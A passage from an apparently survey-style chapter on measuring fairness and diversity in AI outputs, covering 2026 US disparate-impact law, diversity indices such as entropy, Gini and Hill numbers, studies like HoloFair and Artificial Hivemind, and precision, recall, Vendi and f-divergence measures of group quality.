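An evaluator can make the assumption explicit by dividing each group's share of the output by its share of a reference distribution. For example, a model might show women in 20% of its pictures of pilots. If the reference is equal shares, women get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and men get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the ratio is 0.25 and women are the disadvantaged group. If the reference is the US workforce, where 9% of pilots are women, women get 0.20/0.09 = 2.2 and men get 0.80/0.91 = 0.88, so the ratio is 0.40 and men are the disadvantaged group. The four-fifths threshold was meant for real applicants and doesn't apply to either ratio.

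### The law in late 2026

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and make its enforcement a low priority for agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

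In employment, the main agency is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the agency's decision to stop investigations based on disparate impact. The EEOC also asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether its interpretation of the doctrine was constitutional, and on 9 June 2026 the Office answered that it was not. According to the opinion, a business practice only has to be rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and requirements such as aptitude tests are presumptively related to the job. The complainant must also prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

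The opinion would make cases much harder to win, but it does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, to which the Supreme Court extended disparate impact in 2005. Both points matter for AI. According to Gao and his colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

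The four-fifths rule may soon lose its place in federal guidance. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports a plan to rescind the EEOC's interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. The Guidelines never had the force of a statute, since the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Rescinding them would remove the agency's standard method for showing that a test is job-related, but would not remove liability for disparate impact.

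Two related proposals concern data. On 21 July the EEOC (2026) voted to propose ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. The other proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without records of how many people in each group applied, nobody can calculate the selection rates that the ratio compares.

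States and cities have moved the other way. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call the disparate impact ratio an "impact ratio" and require auditors to calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. For a tool that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Groups can have equal shares above the median but still get interviews at different rates if an employer interviews only the top 5%. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

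An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. California rules that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems.

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The EU's anti-discrimination directives contain no four-fifths rule, and courts judge the disadvantage case by case. Separately, the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so it requires conformity assessments and continuing monitoring for them.

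### The dispute over disparate impact

The main argument for the standard, made in *Griggs*, is that a pointless requirement does the same damage to the people it excludes whether or not anyone meant it to. Hiring software strengthens this argument, because the employer may not know why the model ranks one résumé above another, and it is hard to say whose intention to examine. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan by pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Calculating a ratio also requires only a record of who applied and who got through, not access to the model.

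The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the standard pushes employers to discriminate. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful disparate treatment. The Office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so employers are always exposed to disparate-impact claims. Defending a requirement is also expensive, since the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a validation study, depending on the type. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar concern at the Federal Trade Commission that the standard effectively requires companies to make decisions based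 on race.

Defenders can reply that the law already allows for this. An employer can justify a sound requirement, and can drop an unsound one without looking at any applicant's race. The dispute is about dropping requirements. According to the opinion, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this would let a company like Duke Power drop its diploma requirement because the diploma was irrelevant, but not in order to employ more Black workers. Yet employers often question a requirement's relevance because of the imbalance. Both sides can use the ratio, since the opinion accepts statistics as evidence of hidden intent, but they disagree about whether a large, unjustified gap is wrong in itself.

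The developer of a language model could well be tempted to do what the objection describes. Suppose they want to raise the ratio in the first shortlist, where the model picked 60 men and 45 women. Telling the model to favour women until it picks 48 would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8, but a name-swap test would then show that the model treats identical résumés differently depending on the name. If the model had been marking down career breaks that have no bearing on the job, removing that penalty might also raise the number of women to 48, without any difference in how it treats the names. The ratio would be 0.8 in both cases, so a developer who corrects a low ratio should run a name-swap test before and after the change.

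## Shannon diversity, the Gini coefficient and related indices

A diversity index requires only a count of the outputs in each category, whereas the disparate impact ratio requires a pool of applicants and statistical parity requires a reference distribution. The categories can be groups of people, such as those shown as doctors in a set of pictures, or kinds of content, such as the claims a chatbot makes about a historical event. But all these indices reach their best score when all categories have equal shares, so an evaluator who reports one on its own has in effect chosen equal shares as the reference distribution.

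### The formulas

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as part of information theory, to measure how much information a source of messages produces. Ecologists adopted it to describe the mix of species in a habitat, and use the Gini-Simpson index for the same purpose. The Gini coefficient comes from the study of inequality. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) dates its first use on incomes to the 1910s. Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index require shares that add up to 100%, while the Gini coefficient can be applied to any set of amounts, including error rates.

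The earlier 100 pictures of doctors, with 70, 20, 6 and 4 in four groups, can illustrate all of them. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a picture, where the surprise of something with probability p is ln(1/p). A picture from the largest group has a surprise of 0.36, and one from the smallest group 3.22. Writing pₐ for group a's share, the average is

H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.169 + 0.129 = 0.87 nats.

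With four groups, entropy can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, which it reaches when the shares are equal. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, 0.63. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give an entropy of 1.25 bits here but the same normalised figure.

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two pictures drawn at random show different groups:

1 − Σ pₐ² = 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0036 + 0.0016) = 0.46.

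The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between every pair of amounts. For n groups with amounts x₁ to xₙ,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σ xᵢ).

The six pairs of groups differ by 50, 64, 66, 14, 16 and 2 pictures, which add up to 212. The formula counts each pair twice, so G is 424 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.53. The maximum of G is (n − 1)/n, so with four groups it would be 0.75 if one group had all 100 pictures. Howard and his co-authors multiply G by n/(n − 1) to make the maximum always 1, which would raise the doctors' score to 0.71.

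### Effective numbers

An entropy of 0.87 is easier to interpret as an effective number of categories, e^0.87 = 2.4. The pictures are as varied as if 2.4 groups appeared equally often. The corresponding effective number for the Gini-Simpson index is 1/Σ pₐ², which is 1.9 here.

The two figures differ because they give different weight to small groups. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that both belong to one family, now called Hill numbers:

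D_q = (Σ pₐ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The evaluator chooses the order q. At q = 0, the result is the number of groups that appear, however rare. At q = 2, it is the Gini-Simpson effective number. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. The table shows how the result changes if the model stops drawing the smallest group and draws four more doctors from the largest group instead.

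| Order | 70, 20, 6, 4 | 74, 20, 6, 0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| q = 1 (entropy) | 2.38 | 2.04 | 14% |
| q = 2 (Gini-Simpson) | 1.87 | 1.69 | 10% |

Choosing q means judging how much rare groups matter, so an evaluator who is mainly worried about erasure should use a low q.

Effective numbers are also easier to compare. Suppose two models each depict four groups, in shares of 70, 20, 6 and 4 percent, with no group in common. Pooling equal numbers of their pictures doubles the effective number from 2.4 to 4.8, while entropy rises only from 0.87 to 1.56.

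*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) also discusses Jain's index and the Theil index. Jain's index, which engineers use to measure how evenly a network divides its capacity, equals the Gini-Simpson effective number divided by the number of groups, and is 0.47 for the doctors. The Theil index, which comes from the study of income, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares, and is 0.52 for the doctors.

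Raw values of different indices aren't comparable. With six households, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.83, whereas the Theil index can reach 1.79. For six households with 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 thousand euros, the Gini coefficient is 0.50 and the Theil index is 0.43. Because the scales differ, these values don't support Mendez and Kampik's conclusion that the distribution is somewhat fairer by the Theil index.

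### Two measures named after Gini

The Gini coefficient and the Gini-Simpson index are both named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, and in a paper, "the Gini index" can mean either one. As the table shows, the Gini coefficient rises as a distribution becomes less even, while the Gini-Simpson index falls.

| Index | All 100 in one group | 70, 20, 6, 4 | 25 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
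| Normalised entropy | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0 |

With four groups, a "Gini index" of 0.75 means perfect equality if it is the Gini-Simpson index, but complete concentration in one group if it is the Gini coefficient. The two are easy to confuse. Mendez and Kampik define the Gini index by the income formula and add that decision trees, a type of classifier, also use it, but decision trees normally use 1 − Σ pₐ². The formulas distinguish the two measures, since Gini-Simpson uses a sum of squared shares and the Gini coefficient uses a sum of differences.

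### Three uses of the Gini coefficient

When a Gini coefficient is calculated from the number of pictures showing each group, zero means that every group appears equally often. That is desirable for some prompts but not for others, such as a request for pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

When the Gini coefficient is calculated from how often a recommender system shows each item, a low value means that producers get similar attention. In *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021) illustrate why this matters with the example of a film platform that caters only to adults. Cartoons get too little exposure, so their makers earn too little and leave, which leaves children worse off too.

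Suppose such a platform has 1,000 films and shows ten to each of 100 users. If everyone sees the same ten, the Gini coefficient is 0.99. If every film appears on exactly one list, the coefficient is 0, but the platform could achieve that by assigning films at random. Some of the research that Wu and colleagues review makes exposure proportional to relevance instead. An evaluator would test for this by calculating the coefficient on each item's exposure divided by its relevance.

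When the Gini coefficient is calculated from error rates, a low value means the system makes mistakes about equally often in every group. Howard and colleagues proposed this use for face recognition, using error rates from 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups. They preferred the Gini coefficient to a ratio of the highest and lowest rates partly because the ratio is undefined when a group has no errors. But the coefficient depends only on proportions, so error rates of 1% and 2% score the same as 10% and 20%.

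A system can also get a low Gini coefficient by performing equally badly for every group, so the coefficient alone is not enough to choose a system. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked language models that accept images how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. On a benchmark with four ethnic groups, Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient for false matches, 0.020, but its error rate was 49%, about the same as guessing. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model, had an error rate of 29% and a Gini coefficient of 0.293. Accuracy and equality don't always conflict. On another benchmark, FaceLLM-8B had both the lowest error rate and the lowest Gini coefficient for gender.

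### HoloFair: prompts that invite stereotypes

*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used normalised entropy to compare eight image generators. Each model produced 6,000 pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", and 1,000 for each of nine words that may trigger stereotypes: aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy and unprofessional. The choice of words follows a psychological theory that people judge social groups by competence and warmth. A classifier labelled each person's gender (two categories), age (three) and race (five).

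For each prompt type, the researchers calculated the normalised entropy of gender, age and race, then combined the three scores using their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) to stop a high score on one attribute from making up for a low score on another. The model Harmon, for example, scored 0.98 for gender, 0.65 for age and 0.24 for race on neutral prompts, which gives a geometric mean of 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.62.

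Each model received one score for neutral prompts and one for each of nine trigger words. The researchers took the 10th percentile of the nine word scores, which is close to the worst. The final score is the square root of the product of the neutral score and this 10th-percentile score.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Trigger words (near-worst) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-dev | 0.6858 | 0.6702 | 0.6780 |
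| Show-o | 0.7005 | 0.6013 | 0.6490 |
| Bagel | 0.6152 | 0.5004 | 0.5549 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.7820 | 0.3821 | 0.5466 |
| SD3.5-Large | 0.7480 | 0.3693 | 0.5255 |
| Harmon | 0.5320 | 0.4661 | 0.4979 |
| SDXL | 0.8186 | 0.2865 | 0.4843 |
| Blip3-o | 0.4030 | 0.1856 | 0.2735 |

SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, ranked first of the eight models on neutral prompts but seventh overall, so an audit that used only neutral prompts would have rated it the fairest. Its images for neutral prompts were split almost equally between women and men, but with the trigger word "successful" its gender entropy fell to 0.47, equivalent to a 90/10 split. Flux1-dev ranked first overall because the trigger words hardly affected its diversity, although it ranked fifth on neutral prompts.

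Chen and colleagues chose entropy because it falls sharply when a group disappears. With two groups, going from 50–50 to 60–40 lowers the normalised entropy by only 0.03, while going from 90–10 to 100–0 lowers it by 0.47. A measure based on simple differences from equal shares would change by the same amount in both cases.

They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher. The model drew 20 pictures for each prompt and received a larger reward for pictures of groups that were scarce among the 20. The final score rose from 0.52 to 0.68, and the usual measures of image quality hardly changed. But gender entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for "professional" and from 0.40 to 0.31 for "successful", so a developer who looked only at the final score would have missed a growing imbalance in pictures of high-status people.

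### Counting claims

The same indices can measure the diversity of what a model writes about a subject. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the Hill number of order 1 can count models or other categories as well as species. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to factual claims. They were worried about "knowledge collapse", a gradual narrowing of what people can find out as they rely more on language models.

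Researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways, such as by requesting an essay. Another language model broke the answers into about 70 million claims. A program then put two claims in the same category if each implied the other, and the researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each model on each topic.

In the current version of the study, revised in 2026, GPT-5 has the highest average diversity of any model at 2,621, meaning its answers were as varied as a set of 2,621 equally common claims. The first 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, at least 18.7% more than any model. Diversity has grown over the past three years in every model family except Qwen. Letting a model consult web pages before answering increased diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

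A higher diversity score isn't always better, because a false claim raises it as much as a true one. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered together with accuracy and relevance.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure called coverage, based on the share of a list of valid answers that a model produces. This resembles a Hill number of order 0 because a rare answer counts as much as a common one. When asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave only Euclid's proof, although many others exist.

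### Similar answers from different models

When content has no obvious categories, evaluators can convert each answer into an embedding and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. This measure is closely related to the Gini-Simpson index, which is the average distance between two random answers if the distance is 1 for answers in different categories and 0 for answers in the same category. With embeddings, the distance can also fall between 0 and 1.

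Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used this method on 100 open-ended requests that users had sent to chatbots. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

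Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on how similar answers would be without any convergence. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but warn that this only gives a sense of the scale. Two product descriptions of the same phone case will share vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Its size is unknown because neither study collected human answers to the same requests.

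The dispute also concerns the original study's best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model identify what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23.

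That figure depends heavily on how one counts answers that offer several metaphors. There were 132 of these, mostly from five of the models, and each metaphor in them counted separately. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Of these answers, 85% used a river and the rest were scattered over many alternatives, so an effective number close to two doesn't mean there were two main ideas. An evaluator should therefore report the largest category's share along with the effective number.

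The two papers also differ on the remedy. Jiang and colleagues want developers to change both how they train models and how models choose words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt, which users can do themselves, reliably increased diversity.

### When sameness is unfair

If every chatbot compares time to a river, readers lose some variety, but no group is worse off than another. A model that gives everyone the same answer even satisfies individual fairness. Uniform content becomes a fairness problem when it leaves out what belongs to particular people, or when the repeated answer gives some people an advantage.

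Wright and colleagues found evidence of the first kind of loss. They checked which claims in the models' English answers appeared in English Wikipedia and which appeared in the local-language Wikipedia. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for topics from five of eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. Someone who asks about a country's history is therefore more likely to get English speakers' account of it. More variety wouldn't necessarily help, because a model could add hundreds of claims from English sources and still leave out the local account.

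A diversity index can show that a model's answers are concentrated on a few people, but the evaluator has to compare groups to find out who is harmed. If a model asked to name physicists mostly names Einstein, the list is merely dull for a user who wants a subject for a school essay. When users ask for living experts to invite to a conference, the same tendency concentrates invitations on a few people, and it matters whether those left out come mostly from certain countries or are mostly women. Similarity between models makes this worse. When several employers screen applicants with models that make the same judgements, a person rejected by one is likely to be rejected by all of them.

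### What the indices leave out

None of these indices depends on which group has which share. If the model drew 4 white doctors and 70 from the "other" category, instead of 70 and 4, every index would stay the same, while the total variation distance from the profession's actual makeup would rise from 0.15 to 0.51. A model could also draw mostly white people for "successful" and mostly Black people for "poor", and get the same HoloFair score as one that drew mostly white people for both. The indices are therefore poor at detecting stereotypes unless the evaluator also publishes the shares.

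The results also depend on how the evaluator defines the categories. The table shows the same 100 pictures after merging the two smallest groups and after splitting the largest group in half.

| Index | 70, 20, 6, 4 | Merged: 70, 20, 10 | Split: 35, 35, 20, 6, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 2.38 | 2.23 | 3.87 |
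| Gini-Simpson index | 0.465 | 0.460 | 0.710 |
| Effective number (Gini-Simpson) | 1.87 | 1.85 | 3.45 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

After the merger, entropy and the Gini-Simpson index indicate less diversity, while normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient indicate more equality. Howard and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose groups to lower the Gini coefficient. For example, error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give 0.25 on their rescaled version, but merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10, and a score of 0. Howard and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the groups and their sizes. Researchers can also have honest reasons to merge groups. Chen and colleagues merged Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because both annotators and classifiers often disagreed about them, and they accept that this may hide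 bias against either group.

Small samples make outputs look less diverse than they are, because rare categories tend to be missing. If four groups make up 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of the doctors a model depicts, the true entropy is about 0.87, but samples of ten pictures average about 0.71 and samples of 100 average about 0.85. About two thirds of the ten-picture samples contain nobody from the smallest group. For the same reason, small samples tend to exaggerate the Gini coefficient.

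The problem is greater for claims, since many occur only once. Taking equally many claims from every model doesn't solve it, because the sample will miss more of what a diverse model can say, and so understate its lead. Wright and colleagues instead estimated each sample's coverage, here meaning the share of the model's future claims that would fall into categories already found:

V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂].

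In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of categories with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 claims fall into categories of which 20 have one claim and 10 have two, V is about 0.80. The researchers cut the models' samples down to the same coverage before comparing them.

Like overall shares, the indices can hide sorting by role. If a model draws 50 nurses, all women, and 50 engineers, all men, the 100 pictures together have perfect scores for gender, with a normalised entropy of 1, an effective number of 2 and a Gini coefficient of 0. Within each occupation, however, the effective number is 1, the lowest possible. Ecologists face the same problem when two islands each have a single, different species, so they report diversity within each place separately from overall diversity. Ideogram's pictures of Finnish occupations came close to this pattern, with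 an effective number of 2.0 overall but only 1.1 in the occupations where nearly all real workers are women.

Sorting can also occur between attributes. If half the people in a model's pictures are women and half are young, gender and age both get perfect scores, even if all the women are young and all the men are old. Only two of the four combinations appear. HoloFair can't detect this because it scores each attribute separately. Chen and colleagues suggest using the entropy of the combinations in future. This would require more pictures, since 2 genders, 3 ages and 5 races make 30 categories.

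## Quality and variety within each group

A model can depict two groups equally often but depict one of them much worse. Suppose it produces 50 portraits of women and 50 of men. The shares are equal and the entropy over gender is at its maximum, but both measures would be the same if every man's face were blurry or if all the women looked very similar.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found a similar problem in text. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender, and inferred each person's gender mainly from the pronouns. On average, women appeared more often than men. But the words that distinguished the women's texts from the men's, many of them stereotyped, resembled the words the models used when a prompt asked for a woman. This resemblance was on average stronger in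 GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Most of the harmful wording concerned women, so Mickel and colleagues warn that raising women's share of the texts can also spread more stereotypes.

Models can also depict members of a group as too much alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared the answers of people from various groups with those of models standing in for them. The models' answers varied less than the people's for nearly every model, group and measure of diversity. This loss of variety apparently affects some groups more than others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites Lee and co-authors (2024), who found that language models describe subordinate racial groups more uniformly than dominant ones. The survey also describes GPT-4 stories that associated Chinese characters with kung fu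 and called Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Lee and Jeon (2025), cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), likewise found that text about minority identities was more predictable.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are realistic, and recall is the share of the real variety that the model can produce. In symbols,

precision = Q(support of P) and recall = P(support of Q),

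where P is the target distribution, Q is the model's distribution, and the support of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce. To compare groups, an evaluator calculates both figures separately for each group. Blurry portraits of men would lower the men's precision, and lookalike portraits of women would lower the women's recall.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that a single score can't distinguish these failures. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common way to estimate precision and recall from samples. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, and a program draws a sphere around each real image that extends to its third-nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside at least one sphere. For recall,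 the program draws the spheres around the generated images and counts the real images inside them. One version of StyleGAN, a face generator, produced sharp portraits with much the same pose, colours and background, and the method correctly gave it high precision and low recall.

A simplified example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose each image is a single number and each sphere reaches only the nearest neighbour in the same set. The real images lie at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the generated ones at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 12. The real images' spheres cover everything from −1 to 9, so three of the four generated images count as realistic and precision is 75%. The image at 12 is broken, but its nearest generated neighbour is 9.8 away, so its sphere covers the real images at 3, 5 and 7. Recall is therefore also 75%, although the three realistic outputs are nearly identical and recall would be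 zero without the broken image.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing recall with coverage, the share of real images whose own sphere contains at least one generated image. In the example, coverage is 50% with or without the broken image.

Coverage has weaknesses of its own. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six measures of realism and six of variety on simple cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of the tests. They conclude that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another. Scores on every measure also depended on the number of real examples, and for many measures they still did at around 10,000. An evaluator should therefore use the same number of examples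 for each group, or a small group may score differently just because it has fewer examples.

### The Vendi score

Precision, recall and coverage all require real examples for comparison. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, measures variety using only the outputs and a rule for how similar any two of them are, from 0 (wholly different) to 1 (identical). It doesn't need categories either. The formula is

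VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities after dividing every entry by the number of outputs. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a table's structure. Here they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the group shares in Shannon entropy. The result is an effective number of different outputs.

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

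| Similarity of the two outputs | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 (wholly different) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

With n outputs, the score runs from 1 to n, so groups need equally large samples for a fair comparison.

The Vendi score can detect repetition that average similarity misses. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program ranked among the most diverse by average similarity but last by the Vendi score. Most pairs of its molecules were quite different, but it also produced clusters of exact or near duplicates.

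An evaluator has to calculate the score separately for each group, because a single score for all the outputs can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model depicts two groups equally often and no output about one resembles any output about the other. The overall score is then twice the geometric mean of the groups' scores, by a rule that Friedman and Dieng prove. It is 8 whether the groups score 4 and 4 or 2 and 8.

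Random noise also gets a high Vendi score, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score together with a measure of quality. The score depends on how similarity is measured. If the program that compares images has learned little about the faces of some ethnic group, it might rate them all as similar, and the score for that group would be too low even if the generated faces were varied.

### f-divergence

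Precision and recall ignore how often a model produces each kind of output. Suppose half the women in a set of real portraits are smiling and half are serious, while a model draws 90% smiling and 10% serious. Its precision and recall are both 100%, because every portrait is realistic and both kinds occur. An f-divergence also takes the frequencies into account:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σₓ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

For each possible output x, the formula divides its probability in the target by its probability in the model. The function f turns that ratio into a penalty, and the sum weights each penalty by how often the model produces x. A further term covers real outputs that the model never produces. The function must be convex (curving upwards or straight), and f(1) must equal 0 so that the divergence is zero when the distributions match.

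Different choices of f give different measures. With f(t) = t ln t, the measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for these portraits is 0.9 × f(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × f(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, it is the total variation distance, which is 0.4. Earlier sections applied both measures to the shares of groups. This section uses them to compare what the model draws within one group with what it should draw.

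### Right shares, unequal quality

Vérine and colleagues use f-divergences to prove that correct shares do not guarantee equal quality. If a model's group shares match the target's, its overall divergence is the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by their shares:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σₐ πₐ D_f(Pₐ‖Qₐ).

Many combinations of low and high group divergences have the same average. The theorem applies when all groups have equal shares in the target. For any achievable overall divergence ε and any gap γ smaller than ε, a model can match those shares exactly and have an overall divergence of ε, yet have one group whose divergence exceeds every other group's by at least γ. With four groups, ε = 0.10 and γ = 0.08, the model constructed in the proof has a divergence of 0.16 for one group and 0.08 for each of the others, which average to 0.10.

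Their illustration uses numbers instead of people. One group is negative numbers clustered around −0.5, and the other is positive numbers clustered around 0.5. The model is a single bell curve (a Gaussian), rescaled on each side of zero so that each group gets exactly half the outputs. Vérine and colleagues consider all the curves whose overall Jensen-Shannon divergence (another f-divergence) is 1, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Some of these curves fit both groups about equally well. Others fit one group almost perfectly and the other hardly at all, with divergences of 0.02 and 1.98.

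A low overall divergence limits how badly a large group can fare, but it protects smaller groups less. The averaging formula also holds for unequal shares, so a group that makes up half the outputs can have a divergence at most twice the overall figure, while one that makes up 2% can have a divergence up to 50 times the overall figure.

The theorem proves only that such models can exist. To show what one would look like, Vérine and colleagues altered two sets of generated faces that had the correct gender shares. They added mild noise and some duplicates to both genders in one set, and strong noise and duplicates only to the men in the other.

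| | Both genders altered | Only men altered |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all faces | 79% | 77% |
| Recall, all faces | 60% | 60% |
| Precision, men / women | 74% / 72% | 67% / 96% |
| Recall, men / women | 48% / 45% | 1.5% / 91% |

The overall figures are almost the same, although the men in the second set have lost nearly all their variety.

### Faces and biographies

Unaltered models also show gaps, though smaller ones. Vérine and colleagues tested two versions, VP and VE, of a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. Both were trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs that is 44% male. They filtered the outputs until the gender shares either matched the data or were equal, and also trained variants that take gender as an input. Across these tests, the precision gap reached 3.2 percentage points. The largest recall gap in the full results was 9.7 points,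 for a variant that scored 90.9% for men and 81.2% for women.

The gaps were much larger for text. Four small language models, two from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, wrote summaries in the style of Wikipedia biographies. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the largest gaps, at 25.37 points in precision and 15.06 in recall.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
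| Precision | 53.06% | 78.43% |
| Recall | 87.40% | 72.34% |

The women's biographies resembled real ones more often than the men's did but covered less of the real variety, and the same was true for the other three models. The main text says the shares matched Wikipedia's, while the appendix says the researchers filtered only the images. This discrepancy matters little for the gaps, since a group's precision and recall do not depend on its share of the outputs. Across all the experiments, a model's gaps in quality had almost no correlation with how well it met either target for the shares.

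A false biography can still score high on precision, because the measure compares embeddings and a text only has to resemble Wikipedia. One generated biography in the paper describes a baseball pitcher who retired in 1925 and then threw a complete-game shutout in 1928.

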